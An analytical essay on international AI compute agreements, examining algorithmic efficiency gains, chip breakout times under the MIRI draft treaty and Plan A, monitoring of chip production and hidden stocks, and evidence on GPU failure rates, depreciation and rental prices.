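The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. It combines four earlier estimates, giving half the weight to a 3.2-fold gain in the efficiency of running AI models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives a similar figure, about threefold, from the falling prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

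Tadepalli's other three estimates concern training, which matters more for a breakout. They are 2.7-fold a year for language models, 2.5-fold for image recognition, and just 1.09-fold for improvements that work equally well in small and large training runs. Their geometric mean is a little under twofold a year.

Most other estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that puts the gain at two- to sixfold a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling every 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that the gain might be 60-fold.

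The evidence behind the higher numbers is thin. Developers often don't publish how much computing power they used, and models soon reach the top scores on the tests that researchers use to compare them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match an earlier model's capabilities with less training. According to Epoch AI, it estimates gains of 6-, 10- or 20-fold a year, depending on the method. Epoch AI also sees a problem with its own guess of tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though the two designs don't look that different.

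Part of the measured gain may come from better data. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and match its abilities with far less computation. Epoch AI notes that distillation doesn't produce capabilities beyond those of existing models. It would therefore help a violator much less if no model yet had the forbidden capability. MIRI's 60-fold figure measures how quickly developers catch up with existing capabilities, so it may greatly overstate the gain for a violator seeking a new one. Still, progress was very fast even in some studies designed to exclude distilled models.

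Some of the gain from better algorithms depends on the scale of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested old and new designs at small scales and found that the newer ones gain more as training runs get larger. One earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold. For runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the new results suggest it may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. At 2023 levels of computing power, 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, on which today's language models are based. The experiments reached only about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so the results for large models are extrapolations.

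A forbidden run would be large and would benefit fully from methods that work best at scale. Epoch AI estimates that the innovations in that work add up to a gain of about 2.2-fold a year for a run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations. But if most of this gain came from two changes, progress under a cap could be slow for years and then jump. Scher and colleagues worry more about jumps than about a steady threefold gain, because a steady gain would give the parties plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable.

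### The effect on breakout times

The table below, calculated from the two-party example, shows how much depends on the rate. It assumes that both parties can use every improvement. The last column applies to a chip stock of constant size.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Producer's computing time after five years | Non-producer's computing time after five years | Time until a 12-month run takes six months |
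|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 months | 15.5 months | Never |
| 1.09-fold | 2.5 months | 10.1 months | 8 years |
| 1.3-fold | 1.0 month | 4.2 months | 2.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.2 days | 4.8 days | 9 months |
| 3-fold | Half a day | 1.9 days | 8 months |

The relative breakout time is 4.1 in every row, because a shared improvement divides both parties' times by the same number, but the absolute times are very different. Even at 1.3-fold, which is lower than nearly all the published estimates, the producer's breakout time falls below six months in the second year instead of the fourth. The non-producer's breakout time falls below six months in the fourth year, although the non-producer has been losing chips throughout. If each side needs six months to detect a breakout and respond, neither can stop the other by the fourth year.

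A shared improvement also narrows the gap in months. If the producer and the non-producer started on the same day after five years, the producer would finish 11.7 months sooner without the improvement and 3.2 months sooner with a 1.3-fold improvement.

Suppose four of the original 12 months were preparation that better algorithms couldn't shorten. At a threefold yearly gain, both parties would need just over four months after five years, nearly all of it for preparation, and the producer's faster chips would give it almost no advantage. Nobody knows whether such rates could last five years under a cap, so these figures shouldn't be taken literally. But the same pattern appears at lower rates. With four months of preparation and a 1.3-fold yearly gain, the relative breakout time is about 1.4, compared with 2.2 without the gain.

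The ratio also changes if one party keeps its methods secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats efficiency gains as available to every developer but acknowledges that this is a simplification. If only the non-producer had the 1.3-fold gain, its breakout time after five years would be 4.2 months against the producer's 3.8, so better algorithms would nearly make up for its missing chips. If only the producer had the gain, the non-producer's breakout time would be 15.5 months and the producer's 1.0.

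Better algorithms also make hidden sites more useful. After two years of threefold annual gains, a site of 10,000 H100s, small enough for satellites to miss, could do in just over five months what would originally have taken about four years.

Eventually a party might not need to break out. The draft treaty's limit is 500 times lower than a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer could match that run within the limit after about 5.7 years if algorithms became three times more efficient each year, or after about 2.7 years if they became ten times more efficient each year. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

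### Whether a cap would slow the algorithms

Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress too. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much hardware was used to develop 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100s per developer would still have allowed about half of them.

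A simple count treats every innovation as equally important, but the most important one in this period, the transformer, also took little compute. The original experiments used a single machine with eight older chips, whose combined rated speed was less than a tenth of one H100's.

However, the hardware used to develop a typical innovation roughly doubled each year, and if that continued, the median would be around 1,000 H100s by 2028. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and much of the later, larger-scale testing. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully.

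*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training runs keep growing. Capabilities would then stagnate once computing power stopped growing, though a long freeze might push researchers to develop methods suited to small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. A cap that bans large runs but leaves the chips in place offers less protection than this stagnation suggests, because a violator could apply several years of new methods in one large run on its entire stock of chips.

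Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to restrain development for more than a few months. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could, with difficulty, bring hidden chips back under control. Monitors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is feasible while few people can advance the frontier. This monitoring would be less useful if researchers moved to countries that refuse to cooperate, or if a government ran a classified program.

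AI systems that do research would make such restrictions much weaker. Tadepalli models a case close to a frozen stock, in which the computing power available to run AI researchers and the number of human researchers stay fixed. AI progress still accelerates without limit in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of that uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

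## The view that new production should be controlled along with the existing stock

An agreement can limit new chips directly, whereas limiting better algorithms means restricting research. On the third view, an agreement must limit new chips, because equal stocks stay equal only if the parties also settle who gets new chips and how fast those chips may be.

The table below compares breakout times after five years under different rules for new chips. The times are calculated from the two-party example and leave out improvements in algorithms.

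| Rule for new chips | Producer's breakout time | Non-producer's breakout time | Relative breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the producer installs 20,000 current models a year | 3.8 months | 15.5 months | 4.1 |
| Both install 20,000 current models a year | 3.8 months | 3.8 months | 1.0 |
| Only the producer replaces failed chips, with the original model | 12.0 months | 15.5 months | 1.3 |
| Both replace failed chips, with the original model | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 1.0 |
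| Neither installs new chips | 15.5 months | 15.5 months | 1.0 |

Only the last two rules keep the parties equal without shortening their breakout times. To enforce either rule, inspectors have to know what the factories make and where it goes, as well as what is in the existing stock.

### How the MIRI draft treats new chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require tracking AI chips from manufacture to destruction. It would limit unregistered clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, which three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if they work together on a task, or if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. An owner therefore couldn't avoid registration by splitting a cluster between two buildings connected by a fast cable.

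Under Article V, parties bring clusters above that limit into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Anyone who wants to move chips later must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. Concentrating the chips makes them easier to watch and easier to disable if a party attempts a breakout.

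Article VI would require monitoring of AI chip production from fabrication through packaging, testing and assembly. The monitoring would cover fabrication of both the logic chip, which does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory packaged with it. New AI chips must be "immediately tracked and monitored until they are installed in declared CCCs", the draft's abbreviation for covered chip clusters. If monitors can't track a factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips until they can.

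The draft presumes approval of chip sales between parties, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole executive council. It presumes refusal of chip and equipment sales to countries outside the agreement.

### What the draft leaves open about replacement

The draft's retirement rules count broken chips as working until they are certified as destroyed, and forbid owners to salvage or resell the parts without permission.

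The rules on replacement chips are much less settled. The production limit in Article VI is meant "to prevent accumulation of excess chip production capacity that could enable rapid breakout", but the executive council would decide whether to impose it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus, so either country could block the limit and run its factories at full speed.

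A limit on total production also wouldn't determine how the parties share the output. The presumption of approval lets a non-producer buy chips but doesn't oblige anyone to sell them. No rule requires a replacement to match the old chip's speed. The Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their inventories, required its parties to notify each other when they replaced a warship. The draft's updated registers would similarly reveal faster replacements but wouldn't forbid them.

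Article VIII might limit the damage, because it restricts research on the "design of more performant or more efficient AI chips" and on better ways to fabricate them. It does so partly because efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a data center easier to hide. If the technical body banned this research, obsolescence would slow and eventually stop. But the body could instead classify the research as "controlled", which would allow it to continue under monitoring.

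Even a complete ban would leave the parties free to build chips designed before the agreement. Suppose the best of those is twice as fast as the chips in the two-party example. After five years of replacing 20,000 chips a year, the producer would have the equivalent of 200,000 of the original chips and a breakout time of six months. The relative breakout time would be 2.6 instead of 4.1, and the producer's stock would then stop improving.

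The party with the best factories when the agreement starts would gain most from this arrangement. Its rival might try to catch up, but the draft doesn't make clear whether copying an existing process counts as an advance in fabrication. If it does, and the producer also vetoes equipment sales, the rival would depend on the producer's chips for as long as the agreement lasts, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades.

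### Plan A and a growing stock

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, takes almost the opposite approach to chips. It recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Gan modeled a pause under this plan, called Plan A, but the full scenario lets AI advance under joint supervision.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and put auditors in the factories. They trace existing chips through sales records. All chips then go to licensed data centers that both governments can audit. From the early 2030s, companies can train more capable AI under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Scott Alexander wrote the post and some of the scenario's text, but in the post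 he speaks only for himself.

Computing power would keep growing throughout the scenario, and a public dividend tied to it rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The plan tries to slow algorithmic progress instead, through regulation and by making developers publish their methods, so that companies have less reason to invest in discoveries they can't keep secret. A secret lab could read those publications too. In a discussion of the scenario with members of the AI Futures Project, one participant quoted an author as conceding that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation rather than openness.

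Chips therefore keep becoming obsolete under Plan A, and which country gains depends on how the two divide the new ones. Alexander's post describes joint control of the supply but gives no formula for sharing it. He does recognize the same problem in economic growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese after ten years. The plan would confine AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor, which would reveal such a gap but not close it.

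Breakout times would become very short for a party that seized the data centers on its own territory. If its stock of chips doubled every year and algorithms did not improve, a run that takes 12 months at the start would take 11 days after five years. The plan therefore depends on nearly immediate detection and a rapid response. Comments in the discussion mention keeping the large clusters where the other side could easily bomb them.

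For a party that hides old chips, however, obsolescence is a disadvantage under Plan A. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Based on Epoch AI's worldwide count of 20.2 million chips, about 300,000 would be missing. If the legal stock doubled every year, those chips would fall from 1.5% of the total to less than 0.05% in five years, even if none of them failed.

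Scher and colleagues reject this reassurance because they think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The disagreement is about what the parties fear. The share matters if they fear being overpowered by a rival, since their own legal AI could help defend them. But if they fear that someone will build an AI nobody can control, 300,000 hidden chips are just as dangerous however many legal chips exist.

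### Limiting supply or dismantling it

One participant in the discussion prefers "Plan A*", in which algorithms keep improving but governments heavily restrict the supply of chips. The participant thinks this could often provide an extra 15 to 30 years. Obsolescence would matter less because there would be few new chips, though whoever received them would still gain. Breakout times would depend mostly on how much the shortage of chips slowed research, since better algorithms shorten breakout times even when no party gains chips.

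Another participant would go further and have governments destroy the chip factories, many existing chips and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Governments would also destroy the equipment for building those machines and disperse the teams that know how to use all this technology. The participant thinks governments can control physical objects better than ideas, and doubts that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than half.

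Under this plan, no party could gain from newer chips, because there would be none. The participant guesses that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, close to the decade or more that Scher and colleagues suggest. Both are rough judgments that apply only to a party that has kept no chips.

If the chip industry were dismantled, a party that had kept some chips would gain a great deal. One of the scenario's authors replied that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have little strategic advantage under Plan A but might have one in a world without a chip industry. It could spend years making its algorithms ten or a hundred times as efficient while negotiations over restarting AI dragged on. The author thought dismantling the industry might still be as good as Plan A or better.

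The participant answered that chips probably break after about five years and that spies would more likely than not find the project. The first point depends heavily on the failure rate. If 20% of the hidden chips failed each year, about 11% would still work after ten years, but if 5% failed each year, about 60% would. At the lower rate, dismantling the supply chain would leave the violator with most of its chips and everyone else with no quick way to match them.

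### Why factories are easier to watch than hidden chips

All of these plans assume that governments can control new chips. The main reason for optimism is that few companies make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips come from its five-nanometer processes, which probably only two or three plants support. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines these plants need, and two or three companies dominate HBM production. The exception is China's own supply chain, which is growing.

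Existing chips are much more scattered, and many are in sites too small for satellites to find reliably. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily inspectors could find a data center with 1,000 chips, and think clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

Monitors could also lose track of fewer new chips than existing ones. If the world's 20.2 million chips failed at 5% a year, replacing them would take about a million new chips annually. Monitors who missed 1% of those would lose track of about 10,000 a year, or 50,000 in five years, compared with 300,000 if they missed 1.5% of the existing stock. This advantage holds only if production stays close to replacement level. If factories made ten million chips a year, monitors who missed 1% would lose track of 500,000 in five years, and those chips would be newer and perhaps faster than the hidden old ones.

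Monitoring chip factories has its own difficulties. Under the 1987 US-Soviet ban on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors outside a plant could weigh or x-ray the vehicles that left. A chip's function is harder to judge from outside. AI chips are recognizable by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplication circuits, but inspectors would need access to the production line or its records to check for these features. The most important plants are also in Taiwan, whose status China disputes. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the inspection agency, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar agreement for chips.

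Counting chips is also easier than confirming that nobody has tampered with them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* surveys ways to detect tampering between design and manufacture and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It even treats the concentrated supply chain as part of the problem. The risk of tampering matters little for counting chips, but much more if the parties want to rely on security devices built into them.

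### Stored parts and spare chips

Monitors who arrive at a factory when an agreement takes effect can't observe what it shipped before then. A party that expects an agreement could store finished chips, or store logic chips and HBM separately and assemble them later. The MIRI draft would count a warehouse of finished chips as a cluster. Its definition of an AI chip probably also covers unpackaged logic chips but not HBM, and its rules for HBM apply to production. A party might therefore be able to hold a large stock of HBM without having to register it.

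Negotiators could close this gap by requiring an inventory of unfinished parts. Because few companies make HBM, inspectors could compare past HBM deliveries with the number of finished chips and look for a surplus. The draft also allows up to 20 inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block one on its own territory.

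Spare chips are harder to forbid, because a non-producer has good reason to want them. Suppose a party with 100,000 chips and a 12-month breakout time keeps two years of spares. If it expects 5% of its chips to fail each year, it needs 10,000 spares, and using them all would cut its breakout time to 10.9 months. If it persuaded the other side to accept an estimate of 20%, it could hold 40,000 and break out in 8.6 months. Under the MIRI draft, these spares would appear in the register, but nothing would limit their number.

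One solution would be to keep the spares under seal and release each only in exchange for a destroyed chip. A large enough reserve could replace the factories for a time. At a 5% failure rate, ten years of like-for-like replacement would take 50,000 spares, assuming that chips don't deteriorate in storage. A party that seized its reserve on the first day could then break out in eight months, so the reserve would be safer on neutral ground.

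### Restarting idle factories

A limit on production doesn't remove the capacity to produce. If factories slow to replacement level, most of their equipment stands idle, and a party that breaks the agreement can switch it back on. The added chips shorten its breakout time only if they arrive before its existing chips have finished the forbidden run. If the factory takes *r* months to restart and then adds *q* chips a month, breakout takes *T* months, where

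$$N\,T + \frac{q}{2}(T-r)^2 = W$$

*N* is the number of chips the party already has, and *W* is the work the run requires, measured in chip-months. The formula applies when *T* is longer than *r*.

The table uses the 12-month example, in which *N* is 100,000 and *W* is 1.2 million. The factory adds 12,500 identical chips a month, or 1.5 times the original stock in a year. A stock that doubles every nine months would grow by about the same amount. The last column assumes the rival disables all the existing chips at once but leaves the factory alone. Both columns assume data centers are ready for the new chips.

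| Time to restart the factory | Breakout time with existing chips | Breakout time with new chips only |
|---|---|---|
| None, because it never stopped | 8.0 months | 13.9 months |
| 3 months | 9.4 months | 16.9 months |
| 6 months | 10.6 months | 19.9 months |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 25.9 months |

If a party keeps its chips, even a factory in full production shortens its breakout time by only a third, and a factory that needs a year to restart does not shorten it at all. The factory matters more when the agreement relies on disabling a violator's registered chips, because it then gives the violator another way to reach the forbidden capability.

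How long a real restart would take is uncertain, and depends partly on what the factories do in the meantime. The processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so a ban on AI chips alone wouldn't leave the logic factories idle or their staff out of practice. A halt would probably hurt HBM production and advanced packaging more, since they depend more on demand for AI chips. But memory companies would still make ordinary memory, and might keep many of the same people.

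Skills would matter most after a long and complete shutdown. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main hardware companies employ around a million people, of whom perhaps only a few thousand do the crucial research. A government could probably call these researchers back after a year, but after 15 years many would have retired or forgotten details that nobody wrote down. One party could also keep its teams together by giving them permitted work, so the same halt might weaken one side's industry much more than the other's.

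Inspectors would therefore have a reason to keep watching closed factories. The 1987 missile treaty allowed inspections of former production sites for 13 years. Under the MIRI draft, monitoring ends once the technical body is satisfied that a plant has closed or changed its purpose.

The parties could also limit capacity instead of output. A stock of 100,000 chips that loses 5% a year needs 5,000 replacements a year, about 3% of what the factory in the table can make. If the parties kept only enough equipment to produce those 5,000 and dismantled the rest, an immediate return to full production would reduce the breakout time from 12 months to 11.7. The country hosting the remaining equipment could still cut off its rival's replacements, so the parties would have to agree on where to put it.

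## How fast AI chips wear out and lose value

The number of replacement chips the parties need, whether from a factory or a sealed reserve, depends on how many chips fail each year. Most of the examples so far assume that 5% do. Data from real machines imply annual failure rates from under 1% to about 30%. The range is wide partly because some counts include chips that only needed a restart along with dead ones.

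### Interruptions and dead chips

Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Lockwood's online notes on reliability list the main causes, including 148 faulty GPUs, 72 faults in the chips' high-bandwidth memory, 54 software bugs and 35 problems with network switches or cables. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a calculation from another report that counts the GPU and memory faults as failures. At that rate, about 9% of chips would fail each year, and 27% in three years.

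220 faults in 54 days does come to one fault per chip every 11 years. But a run spread over thousands of chips needs all of them working, so it stops when any one has a fault, even one that a reset would clear. The count of interruptions therefore doesn't distinguish chips that returned to service from chips that never did.

In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) tracked 848 Nvidia chips for 855 days in Delta, a research supercomputer in Illinois. The chips were from the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, the H100's predecessor. They logged 63,253 errors, or about 32 per chip per year, but a single chip produced well over half of them. Staff could clear most serious errors by resetting the chip or rebooting its server. On average, a failed server was back in service within about 20 minutes.

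Permanent damage was much rarer. Six chips had memory errors that the hardware could detect but not correct. On four chips, the mechanism that swaps faulty rows of memory for spare ones failed. Most of these errors appeared while Delta was still in testing, and Cui and colleagues think staff probably replaced the chips afterward. If Delta lost ten different chips this way in 2.3 years, it lost about 0.5% of its stock a year. This rough estimate covers only memory faults. Chips also lost contact with their servers 31 times, often because of a loose connection. Counting each case as another dead chip would raise the estimate to about 2% a year.

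Delta also has 320 chips of the H100's generation, which entered service later. In their first months they had ten uncorrectable memory errors and five failed row swaps, a pattern that Cui and colleagues call unusual. They were new and busy only about 20% of the time, so it is too early to tell whether H100s fail more often than A100s.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer had even more error records. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes an analysis of Summit that drew on about 250,000 GPU failure logs from 2020. Summit had 4,626 servers with six Nvidia V100s each, so that is about nine logs per chip in one year. The logs can't each represent a dead chip, because Oak Ridge would have had to replace every V100 about nine times that year. Summit ran from 2018 to 2024, according to the blogger Goedecke,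 but the logs don't show how many V100s failed permanently in those six years, so they are weak evidence for any particular failure rate.

Interruptions still slow a breakout because they reduce the share of time the chips spend on useful work. Meta's run was active about 90% of the time. At that rate, the 145-day run on 100,000 H100s would take about 161 days.

A party can avoid some of this delay by keeping spare chips on standby. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needs 800 chips at once. The job required 160 spare chips if each recovery took 40 minutes, and 40 spare chips if each took five minutes. A party with a frozen stock would have to take those spare chips from that stock.

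### A supercomputer that lost its chips quickly

The worst record comes from Titan, an Oak Ridge supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study that found Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. *GATE* converts this to a failure rate of 0.3 a year and uses it as the depreciation rate for all computing hardware.

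There is good reason not to expect H100s to fail as early as some of Titan's chips did. Those chips failed much earlier than expected, but the replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer. This suggests a problem with the original batch or its installation more than a limit on how long such chips can last.

Newer chips also cope better with the faults that took many of Titan's chips out of service. *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names two errors that could lead to replacement on Titan, an uncorrectable memory error and a lost connection to the server. Delta's Ampere chips kept running after about 71% of their uncorrectable memory errors because they had safeguards that older generations lacked. A state that couldn't get more chips would also probably repair or keep using some chips that Oak Ridge would have replaced.

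Titan still shows a risk to a frozen stock of chips, which might consist mostly of two or three models. A defect in one model could disable a large share of a party's chips within a few years, and an average from healthy machines wouldn't predict that loss.

The next table is calculated from the two-party example. It assumes that a party starts with 100,000 chips and a breakout time of 12 months, and replaces no chips for five years.

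| Source of the estimate | Chips lost per year | Chips left after five years | Breakout time after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, memory faults only | 0.5% | 97,500 | 12.3 months |
| Delta, every lost connection counted as a dead chip | 2% | 90,400 | 13.3 months |
| An academic cluster that lost under 20% in six years | At most 3.7% | 83,000 | 14.5 months |
| Llama 3, every GPU or memory fault counted as a dead chip | 9% | 62,400 | 19.2 months |
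| Titan | 30% | 16,800 | 71 months |

The academic cluster entry is the least reliable, because it comes from an anonymous forum comment that Goedecke quotes. Delta's figures are more reliable, but they cover only 848 chips, which were busy about half the time or less and were still young when the study ended. For recent chips, a loss of 1% to 4% a year seems a reasonable guess, and 5% would be somewhat pessimistic. Nobody has published long-term data on thousands of H100s under constant heavy use.

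Google claims to have eight-year-old chips of its own design running at full utilization, and the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server. Goedecke cites both claims, which show that chips can last that long but not how many failed sooner. A server could stay in service for years while technicians replaced its chips.

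### What accounting lives measure

A company that buys a chip spreads its cost over an assumed useful life. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if the assumed life is four years and $5,000 if it is eight. Assuming the longer life raises reported profits in the first four years, even though the chip is the same.

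In January 2025 Meta extended the assumed life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years. This cut its depreciation for the year by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, according to Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*. Feeley writes that Amazon did the opposite. The two companies buy many of the same chips, so the difference probably reflects how they expect to use the chips more than how soon the chips will break.

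Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, thinks useful lives of five or six years are too long because Nvidia now brings out a new design about every year, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. In November 2025 he estimated that the largest technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. His complaint is mainly about obsolescence, so a chip that newer models have made unprofitable would support his case even if it still worked perfectly.

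Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that A100s sold six years earlier were still running at full utilization. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that better software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that what people once took for a four-year cycle is probably eight years or more. All three are executives at companies that profit if customers believe chips stay useful for longer.

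A contract is better evidence, because a customer has agreed to pay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has signed one for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the model's launch. Some of those chips could be only five years old by then, because Nvidia made A100s until 2024, according to Goedecke. Counting from a model's launch therefore overstates the age of many of the chips a party owns.

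Rajgopal tried to estimate the age of Meta's chips by reconstructing its fleet from public data. He chose Meta because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders and has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have. He argues that even if old chips still work, the accounting may be wrong and the investment may not earn enough, and that investors need information to check each of these separately.

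He also separates several values that people often confuse. Historical cost is what the company paid for the chip, and value in use is what the chip will earn inside the business. Exit value is what a buyer would pay for it today. Replacement value is what it would cost today to buy the same amount of useful work, so it falls when new chips do that work for less money, even if the old chip never fails. None of these values measures how many operations the chip can contribute to a breakout.

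### Rental and resale prices

At the end of 2025, rental prices seemed to support Burry. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports that the price of renting an H100 had fallen from a peak of over $8 an hour to around $2.50. By 17 December it was $2.10, compared with $1.35 for an A100. Kshirsagar thought these prices covered little more than running costs.

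In his note, Kshirsagar responds to Nvidia's claim that companies move old chips to less demanding work, so the chips keep some value. For instance, a company might train models on a new chip for a year or two, then use it to run finished models or sell it for scientific computing. Kshirsagar accepts the logic but doubts there are enough buyers, since Nvidia's sales have grown far faster than the businesses that would buy its used chips. Buyers also need power, cooling and expertise, so most of them are the same companies that already have chips to spare.

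He expected things to get worse as newer chips spread. In a data center with limited power, an old chip uses electricity that could earn more revenue running a more efficient one. He argued that past a certain point, running H100s there would make no sense at any rental price.

Rents fell early in 2026 but rose strongly from the spring. In September, renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour, up 22% in a month, according to a social media post endorsed by Huang and reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Rises Overnight After Strong Week*. That is 56% above Kshirsagar's December figure, although the two figures may come from different price indexes.

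The latest comparison, from late October 2026, uses data that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from Ornn Data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35% since January. Rents had risen 160% for the H200, a later version with more memory, and 120% for the newer B200. Even the A100 cost more to rent than in January. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, puts the H100's increase at 54%. But its figures run from 9% to 143%, exactly the range by which rents exceeded what steady depreciation over six years would predict, so the 54% may be that excess rather than the increase since January.

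Resale prices are also high. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026), another Russian report, cites estimates from Silicon Data, a firm that tracks chip prices. In September 2026 a used B200 sold for 158% of its launch price. The H100 had lost less than half its price in four years, and the A100 was down to about 25% of its original price.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an October 2026 interview on John Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint (2026, episode *Muse Wonder*), that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because "compute continues being constrained" (quoted by Feeley). He expected Meta to keep using its chips for a while after writing off their full cost.

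His explanation is plausible, but the price data can't confirm it. Use of AI services grew quickly in 2026, and shortages of equipment, data centers or electricity could also have raised rents. If new supply caught up with demand, rents could fall again. As Rajgopal warns, the market for used AI chips is thin, and a price taken during a shortage or a glut can be misleadingly high or low.

Some old chips also stay in use because the buildings that house them can't power or cool newer ones. An eight-chip A100 server draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, and many older data halls can supply and cool about 20 kilowatts per rack. Nvidia's recent racks need 120 to 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling. Tom's Hardware points out that an owner who can't install these racks without rebuilding earns more by renting out A100s than by leaving the hall unused.

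### How fast new chips improve

The two-party example assumes that new chips double in speed every two years, which is growth of about 41% a year. Recent designs have sometimes improved faster. Nvidia rates its 2020 A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its 2022 H100 at about 990 trillion, a 3.2-fold gain in two years.

If new chips kept improving at that pace and the producer still replaced 20,000 a year, its stock after five years would equal about 772,000 original chips instead of 318,000. It could break out in about 1.5 months, ten times as fast as a non-producer that lost 5% of its chips a year. The example is therefore sensitive to the rate of improvement, and one step between two generations is slim evidence for a five-year trend.

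Price-performance has improved more slowly. In December 2025 an H100 cost about 1.6 times as much to rent as an A100, so a dollar bought roughly twice as much computation on the newer chip. The designs are two years apart, so this matches a doubling every two years. The comparison depends on rents, which have changed a great deal since then.

Headline figures for new chips often mix several kinds of improvement. Meta says that computing power grows 25-fold across four generations of its own AI chips, from the MTIA 300 to the MTIA 500. The specifications in The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* show that this figure compares the first chip's speed in an 8-bit format with the last one's in a 4-bit format, where each operation is simpler. In 16-bit operations, the gain is about eightfold. Even that comparison is uneven, because Meta built the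 first chip for recommendation systems.

A fairer test compares Meta's MTIA 400, which it began installing in 2026, with the MTIA 500, due in 2027. The newer chip does 67% more 16-bit operations per second but draws 42% more power, so it does only about 18% more per watt. It also has three times the memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read and write data. A party running existing models for many users might value the extra bandwidth more than the extra computing speed. However, these chips are mainly designed for that task and may not represent training hardware.

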